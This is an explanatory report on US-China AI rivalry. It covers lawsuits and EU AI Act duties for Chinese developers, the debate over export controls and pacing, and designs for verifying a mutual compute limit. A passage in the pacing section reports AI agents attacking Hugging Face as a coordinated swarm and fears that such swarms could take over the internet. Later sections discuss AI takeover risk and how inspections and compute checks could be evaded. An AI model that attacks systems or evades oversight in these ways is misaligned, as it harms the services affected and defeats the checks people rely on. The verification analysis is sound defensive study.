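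The studios had already brought similar claims against Midjourney, an American company, so the case isn't simply about China. Chinese companies have made similar complaints. The streaming service iQiyi sued MiniMax in Shanghai over training on iQiyi's material. In February 2024 a court in Guangzhou ordered an AI image service to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, for generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman.

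Even if the studios win, they may struggle to collect damages in Shanghai, since Chinese courts seldom enforce American judgments of this kind. But MiniMax earned more than 70% of its revenue outside mainland China in the first nine months of 2025, so an American court order would hurt the company if app stores and payment companies complied with it. MiniMax has also had to consider shareholders in Hong Kong since January.

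ByteDance gave way to legal pressure from Hollywood before any court had ruled. In February 2026 it released the video generator Seedance 2.0, and a convincing clip of Tom Cruise fighting Brad Pitt soon spread around the world. Disney and Paramount sent legal letters, and Hollywood's trade association accused ByteDance of infringement on a massive scale. Within days ByteDance promised stronger safeguards. It then reportedly postponed the worldwide launch. When it did expand the service, it started with countries such as Brazil and Indonesia and blocked videos made from real people's faces.

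The studios' suit against MiniMax and the letters over Seedance do not concern Kuaishou's Kling. Kuaishou is subject to the general rules, and it would be an obvious next target if the studios won their suit.

| Rule or claim | Whom it is aimed at | What it means for Kling |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese labelling rules | AI services for the public in mainland China | Applies to the Chinese version |
| EU labelling rules | Makers of generators sold in the EU, and people who publish deepfakes | Applies to the version sold in Europe |
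| US Take It Down Act | People who publish intimate images, and sites that host them | Probably applies where Kling displays users' videos |
| Hollywood studios' suit | MiniMax (Hailuo) | No direct effect, but a possible precedent |
| iQiyi's suit in Shanghai | MiniMax (Hailuo) | No direct effect |
| Studios' letters of February 2026 | ByteDance (Seedance) | No direct effect |

### What the EU AI Act requires

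Copyright and privacy law deal with a service's harm to particular people. The EU's AI Act also regulates the models themselves, including their most dangerous capabilities. Its rules for general-purpose models apply to any company that offers one in the EU, wherever the company is based and whether or not it charges. A company can offer a model by selling access online or by putting the weights on a public site where Europeans can download them. Moonshot could therefore come under the Act by uploading Kimi to Hugging Face, even without an office or contract in Europe.

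Besides chatbots, the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 cover models that turn text into images or video, if training took more than about 10²³ FLOP. Kuaishou has not published how much compute it used to train Kling, but as a leading video model, Kling has very probably passed that threshold.

A developer's duties under the EU AI Act depend on how dangerous the model is and whether its weights are freely available. Models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", carry the most duties.

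| Duty | Ordinary closed model | Ordinary free open-weight model | Model with systemic risk, open or closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Give information to companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if the company is foreign | Yes | No | Yes |
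| Test for serious risks, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft | No | No | Yes |

DeepSeek's V3 used 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, so by the rule of 6 × N × D it took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of the threshold. As a free open-weight model, it would have only the copyright duties. MiniMax's M4 uses 66 billion parameters for each token. If it trained on a typical 30 trillion tokens, it took about 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and MiniMax would have all the EU duties in the last column even if it published the weights.

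A company loses the exemption for open models if it charges for the model or restricts who may use it, for example by requiring large businesses to get a separate licence. Moonshot released Kimi K3 under its own licence, so it can't assume that the exemption applies.

The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. Since August 2, 2026, it has been able to demand a company's documents, test its models and order it to reduce a risk. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn from the European market, and it can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025, such as V3 and R1, have until August 2027 to comply.

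For any company with a turnover below €500 million, €15 million is more than 3% of turnover, and a fine of that size could be painful for a start-up like MiniMax. Kuaishou's revenue was about 127 billion yuan in 2024, most of it from its video app rather than Kling. If the Commission counted the whole group's revenue, 3% would be about 3.8 billion yuan, or over $500 million. That is more than twice Kling's annualised revenue at the end of 2025, so Kuaishou would do better to comply or withdraw Kling from Europe than to pay.

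### Who has signed and who has stayed away

The Commission's first list of companies that had signed the EU's code of practice, published in August 2025, had about two dozen names. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, but no Chinese companies. Some American companies did not fully sign either. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. DeepSeek's new risk policy uses much of the code's language, but this creates no obligation to the EU.

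It is harder to find out which Chinese developers have appointed a representative, because the Act sets up no public register. The Act requires a written mandate, which the representative must show to the Commission's AI Office on request. The Garante's complaint in 2025 was about the separate representative that the GDPR requires for data protection, and a company could have appointed one without the other.

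Some Chinese developers have preferred to leave the EU market rather than take on legal duties there. Tencent's licences for several of its Hunyuan models forbid their use in the EU, Britain or South Korea. The weights remain online, and Europeans can download them in minutes. But under the Commission's guidelines, a European business that ignores such a ban and builds a product on the model can become legally responsible for it in Tencent's place, so careful European companies avoid Hunyuan.

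### How far these rules reach into Chinese training

Market rules can change what a Chinese company does in a particular country within weeks or months, as the cases against DeepSeek and ByteDance show. These rules work best when a company can comply by adding a filter or a label, or by writing a new privacy policy. None of the governments involved has used them to make a Chinese developer train a smaller model or delay a training run.

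The AI Act is intended to regulate some training. Its copyright duty is meant to apply wherever a company trains its model, so a developer in Beijing that sells in Europe is supposed to respect European publishers' refusal to let AI companies use their work. The duty to assess serious risks begins before a model goes on sale. But both duties depend on the company offering that model to Europeans. If DeepSeek trained a much more capable model and used it only for its own research in Hangzhou, the Act would normally impose no duties.

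The EU could in theory go further and refuse to admit any model from a company that has trained one above some limit. DeepSeek would probably leave the EU market, since Europe brings it little money. A company with more European customers could offer them an older model while it trained a larger one at home. European businesses would get worse products, and the larger model would still exist. The rule would also have to cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which would bring the EU into conflict with the US government.

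The rules also leave a gap for copies that other people have modified. Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who modifies a model becomes its new provider only if the modification took more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For M4, on the estimate above, that would be about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, more than DeepSeek used to train V3. Removing a model's safeguards takes a tiny fraction of that, so the people who did it would not have a provider's duties, and MiniMax could hardly be expected to supervise them.

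The EU can get information from companies that stay in its market. Developers of models with systemic risk must document the compute and energy used in training, the sources of the data and how they tested the models. The Commission can check some of the test results by running a model itself, but it has no inspectors in Chinese data centres, so it would mostly have to trust the company's compute figures.

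## Whether pressure makes an agreement more likely

Chip controls, blocked accounts and European fines have all hurt Chinese developers, but none has made a developer limit its training. Only Beijing could impose such a limit on all of them, and it would want the Americans to accept the same one. Western experts disagree about whether pressure makes such a deal more likely. Some would keep up the pressure and sign no agreement, some would combine pressure with an offer to coordinate, and some think pressure increases the fear that drives the race.

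### Keeping the lead and signing nothing

In *AI Dialogue with China*, published a week before a Trump-Xi summit, the free-market think tank R Street Institute argues against any binding deal. It welcomes a crisis hotline, voluntary norms and talks on military AI, because none of them would hold back American companies, but it opposes enforceable limits. R Street argues that countries that kept their word lost out when Japan walked out of the interwar naval treaties and when the Soviet Union secretly built biological weapons after signing the 1972 ban. It expects an AI agreement to turn out worse, because nobody could tell a research programme that complied from one that cheated.

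R Street is right that a model's parameter count is a poor guide to what the model can do. But its argument is stronger against limits on AI-run research than against a cap on training compute, which outsiders can check more easily.

The Trump administration mostly shares this view of treaties, as do some of its supporters in the press. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with Trump against the slowdown that Dario Amodei proposed in September. But the administration has been much less consistent about keeping the lead. When it let Nvidia sell the H20 again in return for a share of the revenue, Fortune (2025) wrote that Trump seemed to be treating chip controls as tools for economic dealmaking. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology, had told a Fortune conference in July, after Trump first announced that H20 sales would resume, that there was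 "no real leadership on this issue with the White House now".

### Chip controls with an offer to coordinate

Anthropic wants both a bigger lead and an agreement, and thinks the lead would help get the agreement. It argued this in *2028* (2026), published on May 14, while Trump was in Beijing.

The paper describes two scenarios for 2028. In one, Washington has stopped chip smuggling, closed off Chinese access to rented compute and blocked distillation, and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, it has let all three continue, and China is only a few months behind. Anthropic expects the close race to be more dangerous, because companies would rush out models without proper testing and governments would be afraid to regulate them. It also thinks safety talks with China will go best when the American lead is large.

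A lead of that size is possible in theory. Anthropic cites an estimate that tighter controls would leave the United States with about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows twelvefold a year, an elevenfold shortage means a delay of ln 11 / ln 12 years, or just under 12 months. If it grows only 3.3-fold, the delay is 24 months. But both figures assume that Chinese laboratories get nothing from American ones, and Chinese laboratories have always stayed closer than one would expect from their compute.

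Anthropic is less clear about why a larger lead would produce a deal. It says the lead would give Washington leverage, but it doesn't say what Washington would offer Beijing in exchange for accepting a limit. If the United States were two years ahead, it would also need an agreement less, and Beijing would know that.

By September, Amodei had become more worried about American laboratories, including his own. He gave two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026): AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face as a coordinated swarm. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over much of the internet. The AI Futures Project noted that in July more than 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had signed an open letter asking Washington to support an international effort on pacing.

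Amodei proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have. Anthropic committed to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Amodei argued that the second step, the slowdown, must be "limited by the lead" that American companies have over authoritarian regimes, chiefly the Chinese Communist Party. If they slowed down by more than that, projects associated with the party would pull ahead. Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, quotes these passages to attack them. Amodei thought the Chinese projects would run the alignment risks that American companies were trying to prevent.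 Even if they avoided those risks, they would be "in a position to militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wanted Washington to withhold chips and chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling, rented compute and distillation.

Amodei wants both controls and coordination because the American lead is only about three to seven months, and he thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger. The rest of that time has to come from a larger lead or from China slowing down too.

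Some researchers think the United States can already safely slow down by more than those few months. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that the United States has nine times as much AI compute as China, and argues that this matters more than a few months of research. As AI does more of the research itself, more compute means more AI researchers and more experiments. The paper also considers the objection that China might pool its compute while American companies could not. If five American companies split the American compute equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a single Chinese project.

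In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) kept the third step and tied it more closely to export controls. He wanted Washington to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and he backed the three export control measures in the defence bill. He welcomed the incident channel but called stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, summarises Amodei's answer to people who worry about China as saying that America has other ways to restrain China and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

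Betz (2026) reported on December 7, in *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*, that Amodei would support a pause if it were part of a verifiable global freeze that included China. This is consistent with calling a pause infeasible, since he may not expect the condition to be met, but it is harder to reconcile with calling one "undesirable".

### Putting mutual restraint first

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state newspaper Global Times then gathered Chinese researchers to argue this at greater length (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admits he needs China's cooperation while openly trying to widen America's lead over it. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic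 competes with Chinese open-source models.

Xiao's point is a fair reason to read Amodei's advice on chips with some suspicion, since following it would hurt Amodei's competitors, but the advice could still be right. We also can't tell from the ministry's complaint whether Beijing would accept a limit if the controls went away.

Several Western critics also think the pressure is self-defeating. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) makes the most worrying version of this argument. He agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but warns that an overwhelming American lead could make Beijing think it was running out of time to act. He cites a 2025 FP Analytics report, which raised the possibility that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort if they thought American companies were close to human-level AI. Taiwan makes most of the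 world's advanced AI chips, so a move against it would be a disaster for both sides.

Shultz objects to Amodei's assumption that Chinese developers don't care about losing control of AI. DeepSeek's risk policy and the latest Chinese safety framework support Shultz, at least on stated concern. Amodei has a better case on practice, since most Chinese laboratories have published little. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues more broadly that the competition has held up an international framework for AI safety. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that the United Nations should lead on verification, which Washington would almost certainly reject.

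Mowshowitz, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei in supporting the chip controls, but thinks the aggressively adversarial way Americans talk about them makes good outcomes less likely.

Some distrust in Beijing would remain whatever Americans said. An American columnist who favours a deal told a Chinese counterpart that Washington and Moscow had slowly learned to coordinate on nuclear weapons after nearly going to war over Cuba in 1962. The counterpart replied that this had turned out badly for the Soviets (Townhall's *Trump Has the Cards for an AI Deal With China*).

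### How Beijing can answer pressure

China's best reply to pressure is to restrict exports of rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets, lasers and many other parts. Makers of cars, weapons and chipmaking tools all need them, and China refines around 90% of the world's supply. In April 2025, two days after Trump announced steep new tariffs, Beijing began requiring export licences for seven of the metals and for magnets made with them. Within weeks, some foreign car plants had to stop work because they lacked magnets.

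In October 2025 Beijing expanded its export controls and targeted AI directly. It added five more metals and claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths accounted for as little as 0.1% of their value. That claim closely copied the American rule on foreign goods made with American technology. Officials would decide case by case whether to allow exports for making advanced chips and for AI research with possible military uses.

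Like the chip controls, this leverage should weaken over time. New mines and refineries take years to build, but each threat gives Western governments another reason to pay for them.

Beijing's other options are weaker:

- **It can stop Chinese companies from buying American chips.** The Cyberspace Administration told them not to buy from Nvidia in the autumn of 2025, during arguments over soybeans and TikTok (ChinaFile's *Chips and Soybeans*). This now costs Nvidia little, but it leaves Washington with less to bargain with.
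- **It can investigate American companies.** China's market regulator opened an antitrust case against Nvidia in December 2024, a week after Washington restricted memory chips. It announced a preliminary finding against the company in September 2025, while trade negotiators were meeting in Madrid. A case against Qualcomm, another American chip designer, followed in October.
- **It can use foreigners' reliance on cheap Chinese models.** American start-ups and cloud companies would lose future releases if Beijing kept new weights at home. They would keep the models they already have, though, and Chinese developers would lose users to American competitors.

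Cheap models may be more useful for gaining influence than as something to withhold. In Anthropic's darker scenario for 2028, Huawei and Alibaba run data centres across poorer countries and offer models that are slightly worse than American ones but good enough. Huawei can spare the chips because customers in China are using American chips that they bought, smuggled or rented.

### How the truce ties AI to tariffs and minerals

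The two governments' measures became part of one bargain in the autumn of 2025. On September 29 Washington extended its export blacklist to the subsidiaries of listed companies. Ten days later China announced new rare earth rules. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff, and on October 30 he and Xi met in South Korea and agreed to a truce. TBPN Digest's *Former NSC official Chris McGuire on the US-China tech freeze* (2025) describes the truce as a freeze for a freeze.

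| When | What Washington did | What Beijing did |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Raised tariffs, then stopped H20 sales | Required licences for seven rare earths and their magnets |
| September to October 2025 | Extended the blacklist to subsidiaries | Added five rare earths and claimed control over foreign goods containing them |
| October 30, 2025 | Suspended the subsidiary rule for a year and cut a tariff | Suspended the October controls for a year and promised to buy soybeans |
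| December 2025 | Allowed H200 sales in return for 25% of the revenue | Limited purchases of the chips |

As the Carnegie Endowment pointed out, Trump got the October truce without offering American chips, then approved sales of the H200 to China six weeks later, apparently for nothing in return. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) calls the revenue share a "pay-to-play scheme". The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says Washington approved the sales because it had become afraid of trade disruption. The risk consultancy RANE (2025) had predicted in August that putting trade first would embolden Beijing to ask for looser controls.

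The truce makes AI policy hard to separate from trade. A Commerce Department official who wants to tighten a chip rule has to consider whether American carmakers will get their magnets, and a dispute over soybeans can sour a meeting about AI incidents. The truce doesn't stop every new measure, since Washington still restricted rented compute in November 2026. But it now expires on January 10, 2027, and any big step before then will affect the talks on renewing it.

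### A two-player example

Game theory can show more precisely where the three camps disagree. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) uses it to explain why slowing down alone is so hard for a country. Suppose each country chooses either to restrain its developers or to race, without knowing what the other will do. The numbers in this table are invented, and higher is better.

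| One country's payoff | The other restrains | The other races |
|---|---|---|
| It restrains | 4 | 0 |
| It races | 3 | 2 |

Let p be the probability that the other country shows restraint. Restraint is worth 4p on average, and racing is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p. Restraint is at least as good as racing if 4p ≥ 2 + p, which means p must be at least 2/3. Both countries would prefer joint restraint here, but each needs to be fairly confident that the other will show restraint too.

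Now suppose that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner gains lasting military superiority. Racing is then worth 5p + 2(1 − p), or 2 + 3p, and restraint would be better only if p were greater than 2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, racing is always the better choice, however much the two countries trust each other.

R Street's argument assumes something like this second game, in which a country that cheats secretly gains a decisive advantage. People who put restraint first tend to assume the first game. Winning isn't worth much if a country that races alone is likely to lose control of what it builds.

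Amodei's position contains some of both. He fears that a Chinese lead would bring military domination, which makes racing alone very valuable, and also that hurried development could end in disaster, which makes it less valuable. Both outcomes are possible, and the payoff from racing alone depends on how likely each one is. Bauschard sees a contradiction, because Amodei treats AI as hard to control when he discusses safety and as a controllable weapon when he discusses China. If Beijing and Washington came to see loss of control as the more likely outcome, they would move towards the first game without any change in trust, which is a good reason to share evidence about incidents.

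Pressure can affect the first game in several ways, and they have very different results.

| What changes in the first game | How likely the other side's restraint must be for restraint to pay |
|---|---|
| Nothing | At least 2/3 |
| Early detection raises the payoff of restraint alone from 0 to 1 | At least 1/2 |
| Pressure costs China 1 whatever it does | At least 2/3 |
| Pressure costs China 1 only if it races | At least 1/3 |
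| A deal leaves China in second place, so joint restraint is worth only 3 to it | Certain |

Early detection helps because a country that discovers it is restraining itself alone can change course before it has lost much. A big lead gives the United States the same protection. This is the best argument for Amodei's combination, because chip controls can make Washington more willing to risk slowing down.

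If Washington keeps its export controls on chips whatever Beijing does, China is worse off in every box of the table but has no more reason to restrain its developers than before. The controls could even make a deal less likely by reducing Beijing's trust in Washington. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 70% chance that Washington will restrain its own companies. If a new chip rule lowers that to 60%, China goes from just above the threshold for restraint to just below it and decides to race.

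Pressure works best on China when it depends on what China does. Goldstein and Salib (2026) propose something close to this in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*. They think China will never accept a pacing deal that keeps it permanently in second place, so Washington should be ready to throttle Chinese AI and then offer to stop in exchange for mutual pacing. "Holding the line" on chips whatever China does is a different policy, although it could use the same controls.

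The example leaves out a lot, including that the real players choose repeatedly and that neither government knows the other's payoffs. But it shows why people can agree on every fact about the chip controls and still disagree about whether they help.

### The record of 2025 and 2026

Washington has had some success with talking without signing anything. It got the dialogue, the plan for an incident channel and an understanding on military AI without limiting any American company, much as R Street recommended. It has been less successful at keeping its lead. The UK's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability had narrowed by July 2026, and the administration itself had approved sales of the H200 chip to China. A bigger lead also wouldn't have prevented that month's incidents, because they involved American models.

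The record of pressure combined with an offer is mixed. Pressure hasn't stopped Beijing from talking. Its negotiators held the first AI talks with Bessent six days after the state press attacked Amodei's essay, and weeks after US agencies accused Chinese companies of distillation. Fear of falling behind may even have helped. After Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, a Chinese cybersecurity analyst wrote that China was still sharpening its swords while the other side had mounted a "fully automatic Gatling gun" (quoted by Anthropic). A month later Xi agreed to the dialogue. The timing suggests a connection but proves little, because the visit had a long agenda and both sides wanted results.

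But the pressure has not produced a limit, and Washington has not always been able to keep it up. Washington suspended the subsidiary rule about a month after announcing it, because China could cut off minerals that American factories needed. Any plan to keep chip restrictions in place for years has to include another source of rare earths. The lead of 12 to 24 months hasn't appeared either, but this isn't yet a fair test, because Washington restricted rented compute only in November and Anthropic announced its stronger defences against distillation only in October.

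The critics' remedy is the least tested of the three. Washington eased its controls twice, with the H20 and the H200, and Beijing responded by discouraging purchases. So easing the pressure does not lead to cooperation by itself. But both times Washington asked for money and not for anything on AI safety, so neither case tested whether Beijing would accept an offer of mutual restraint.

One good piece of evidence supports the critics' point about tone. In July 2025 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, explained the H20 sales by saying he wanted Chinese developers to get "addicted" to American technology. The sales were a concession, but Chinese officials reportedly found the remark insulting, and it contributed to their campaign against the chip.

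Nobody has yet put pressure on Beijing that it could end by accepting a limit on frontier AI. Washington would have to name the controls it was willing to relax and the limit it wanted in return, and Beijing would have to believe that Congress would agree. The two governments could try this in the talks on renewing the truce, where they will already be deciding which measures each side suspends. But an AI limit agreed as part of a trade truce could collapse over a dispute about tariffs or soybeans.

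## How a mutual limit could be designed and checked

Researchers have drafted several limits that Washington and Beijing could both adopt, from a near-total halt on training to a rule about safety tests. Stricter limits would require each country to let the other see more of its AI development. Most designs rely on monitoring compute, because nobody can build a frontier model without it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) gives this as a main reason for having inspectors check compute.

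### A draft treaty to halt frontier training

The most detailed draft comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its staff fear that superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task, could wipe out humanity if companies build it before anyone knows how to control it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes to stop AI from becoming more capable, possibly for decades, while people keep using existing models.

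| Compute used | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, below 10²² FLOP | No restriction |
| New model, 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| New model, above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start far below today's frontier. DeepSeek's V3, a 2024 model, took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, more than three times the cap. Scher and colleagues set the cap low because nobody can predict how much compute would produce a dangerous model, and because better methods get more capability from each FLOP. They also limit further training of existing models, because a treaty could not recall open-weight models that people have already downloaded but could forbid anyone to improve them much.

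A company planning a run in the monitored range would go through these steps:

1. Report the run. The company gives a new technical body its training code, its data and an estimate of the compute.
2. Get approval. American and Chinese inspectors at the site check that the code uses only methods on an approved list. Either country can refuse.
3. Train under supervision. The technical body can ask for saved copies of the model, and can pause the run if the model shows worrying abilities.

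Although inspectors could not carry data out of the building, Moonshot would have to show its training data and methods to Americans, and Anthropic would have to show its own to Chinese officials.

The draft would also require each country, within 120 days, to put every group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (which cost about $500,000 in 2025) into declared buildings. Each country would hand over a register of the chips' locations, types and serial numbers, update it every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

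Finally, the draft restricts research that would make general-purpose models better or cheaper to train, make it easier to spread training across small hidden sites, or improve AI chips and how they are made. The restrictions on chip research would hurt China most, because Huawei and SMIC are well behind Nvidia and TSMC and the treaty could keep them there. In return, Chinese companies could normally buy foreign AI chips, because the draft presumes approval for sales between members. Sales of chipmaking machines would need the consent of both governments. China would have more chips than it does now but would still depend on other countries for them.

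Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for this treaty doesn't exist, so they outline a gradual route to it. In the first stage, the two leaders would promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on power grids, hospitals or banks. Their governments would also declare some of their chips and start research on verification. The second stage would add secure channels between senior officials and a confidential yearly exchange of information about each side's most important AI systems, including where the data centres are.

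The incident channel agreed in September 2026 belongs to the second stage, but most of the first stage is still missing. In an interview summarised by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, said the United States should instead regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match the rules.

### A rule on testing and release

A much lighter agreement would restrict the release of models but not their training. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) give the example of requiring developers to test each new frontier model for how much it would help someone obtain weapons of mass destruction. If the tests showed an unmanageable risk, the developer would have to fix the problem and test again before releasing the model widely.

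Washington and Beijing would need to agree on the tests, the pass mark and how long a developer must wait between hosting a model and releasing its weights. The case of Kimi K3.1 Pro suggests that two months would be enough, since Britain's AI Security Institute published its fuller cyber tests 46 days after Moonshot began hosting the model.

This rule is fairly easy to check for an open-weight model. Testers can calculate a hash of the file they tested, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and compare it with the hash of the published file. A hosted service is harder to check, because the company could test one model and then run another on its servers.

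A release rule also does little about models that companies keep for themselves. The attacks of July 2026, for example, happened during the companies' own tests.

Some rules the AI Futures Project proposed for American companies fall between these two designs. One would reserve most of a company's compute for outside customers. A company could get around that by having a customer generate training data and buying it back, so the group would also ban companies from buying AI-generated data or training on what their customers do. In a treaty, the two governments would have to agree on the auditors, which would take longer than letting one government choose them. If they needed to stop quickly, before they had good verification tools, each might have to switch off most of its AI chips.

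The group's ideal rule would cap the chance that a company's work leads to an irreversible AI takeover at a level such as 1% a month. Independent assessors with the same access as employees would estimate that chance. Over a year, this cap would allow each company a risk of about 11% (1 − 0.99¹²). The group admits that this is extremely high, but thinks that even 1% a month might be hard to achieve once AI is improving itself very quickly. The two governments would also struggle to agree on estimates that depend so much on judgement.

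### Plan A

The AI Futures Project has also written a much longer plan for an agreement with China, *AI 2040: Plan A*. It describes a scenario in which a deal delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary by the blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains how the deal works. The two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips and track down 98.5% of the existing ones. They move the chips to "whitesites", data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Companies such as DeepSeek and OpenAI keep training models there, under a capability ceiling that both governments raise together. In the mid-2030s, the governments hold the ceiling at about the level of the best human experts and use systems at that level to work out how to make stronger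 ones safe.

| | MIRI's draft | Testing and release rule | Plan A |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it restricts | Training runs and research | Release of dangerous models | How capable the best models may be |
| Can companies build stronger models? | No | Yes | Yes, up to a rising ceiling |
| What each side must check | Nearly all chips, and researchers | That the company releases the model it tested | Nearly all chips |

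The two plans for a slowdown differ most on how long a deal could last. MIRI wants a treaty that could hold for decades, but Alexander expects any long-running deal to fall apart eventually. He notes that START and New START, the treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, lasted a few decades between them, while the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Plan A therefore aims to solve the main safety problems within a decade or two. If Alexander is right about treaties, MIRI's draft could end with the problem unsolved and a great many chips ready for a new race. But MIRI thinks making superintelligence safe may take much longer, in which case Plan A's schedule could be too short.

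### Counting chips from factory to data centre

Inspectors would need to know how many AI chips exist before they could check what the chips are doing. New chips are easier to count than existing ones because so few factories make them. Inspectors at TSMC, SMIC and the memory makers could log each chip's serial number as it left the factory and match it with data centre registers.

Factory monitoring has a precedent in the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which let American and Soviet inspectors weigh vehicles leaving certain missile plants and sometimes x-ray them. Chips are harder to identify from the outside than missiles, but Scher and colleagues think inspectors could recognise AI chips by their large amounts of high-bandwidth memory and their circuits for multiplying matrices.

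Taiwan makes most of the best chips, and Beijing would object if Taiwan signed a treaty as a state. Taiwan's nuclear inspections offer a model for getting round this. Taiwan is not a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it accepts inspections under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog.

Chip factories would have to reveal how much they produce, who their customers are and probably how many of their chips fail. Washington would learn a lot from SMIC's failure rate about how well US export controls work. Most of this reporting is bookkeeping that could start soon, but it would not cover chips that already exist.

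Governments could look for older chips through sales records, police powers and interviews with the technicians who build data centres. China's smuggled chips would be a particular problem because they may amount to more than a million H100-equivalents. By registering them, Beijing would admit that its companies had evaded American law, so a treaty would probably need an amnesty.

### Inspecting the sites

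Inspectors at a declared data centre would compare the serial numbers on the racks with the register. This needs no new technology. American and Russian inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I, and the IAEA monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities. The host would have to reveal its equipment and building layout. Inspectors could confirm that the chips were there, but not what they had been computing.

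The MIRI draft allows "challenge inspections" of undeclared sites. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year. Until the inspectors entered, foreign officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. That might catch someone driving away with the chips, but it would not stop the staff from wiping the computers.

A more serious flaw is that an inspection needs the consent of the whole council, which would include both the United States and China. Either could therefore veto an inspection of its own territory, though a veto would look suspicious. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives countries no right to refuse a challenge inspection, but no member has ever asked for one.

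### Checking what the chips are computing

An inspector who finds 50,000 chips in the right building still has to find out whether the chips are running models for customers or training a banned model. Baker and colleagues describe three technical ways to check.

| Method | What the inspector gets | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside the chip | A protected record of the software, model and data that the chip used | The chip's maker could build in a hidden way to falsify the record |
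| Taps on the cables between chips | A copy of the data passing between chips, to compare with what the owner declared | Someone could tamper with the tap, or use it to steal the model |
| Power meters and repeat calculations | A check that the declared work is real and accounts for all the electricity used | An owner could design false work that looks real |

All three could expose the model, the data and the code, which are a company's most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues would therefore let secure computers do the comparison and give inspectors only the result. With repeat calculations, for example, the owner would declare all the work its chips had done, divided into segments. Inspectors would pick some segments at random and run them again on a small computer cluster that both countries trusted. If the owner had falsified a fraction f of the segments and inspectors repeated k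 of them, the chance of catching at least one would be:

1 − (1 − f)ᵏ

If 5% of the segments were false, 60 checks would give a 95% chance of catching at least one, so inspectors would not have to repeat a whole training run. But the owner might leave a banned run off the list, so inspectors would also have to use power meters to confirm that the declared work accounted for all the electricity.

Some limits are easier to check because they restrict what the hardware can do. Chips exchange far more data when training a model than when answering users' questions, at least with the methods of 2025. If inspectors replaced the fast cables in a data centre with slow ones, the chips could still run existing models but could not easily train large new ones.

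None of the three methods is ready to use against a government determined to cheat. Alexander says the tools for Plan A would take one or two years to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for secure features inside chips, with weaker versions possible in months. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a design that governments could fit to existing chips, but engineers have not yet tested it by attacking it in a laboratory. The same paper says that checking only a total, such as the FLOP used to train a model, would probably not be enough.

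*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report by Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart, argues that on-site inspectors could fill some of the gap until the tools are ready. Where inspections were not enough, the MIRI draft would require the owner to turn the chips off.

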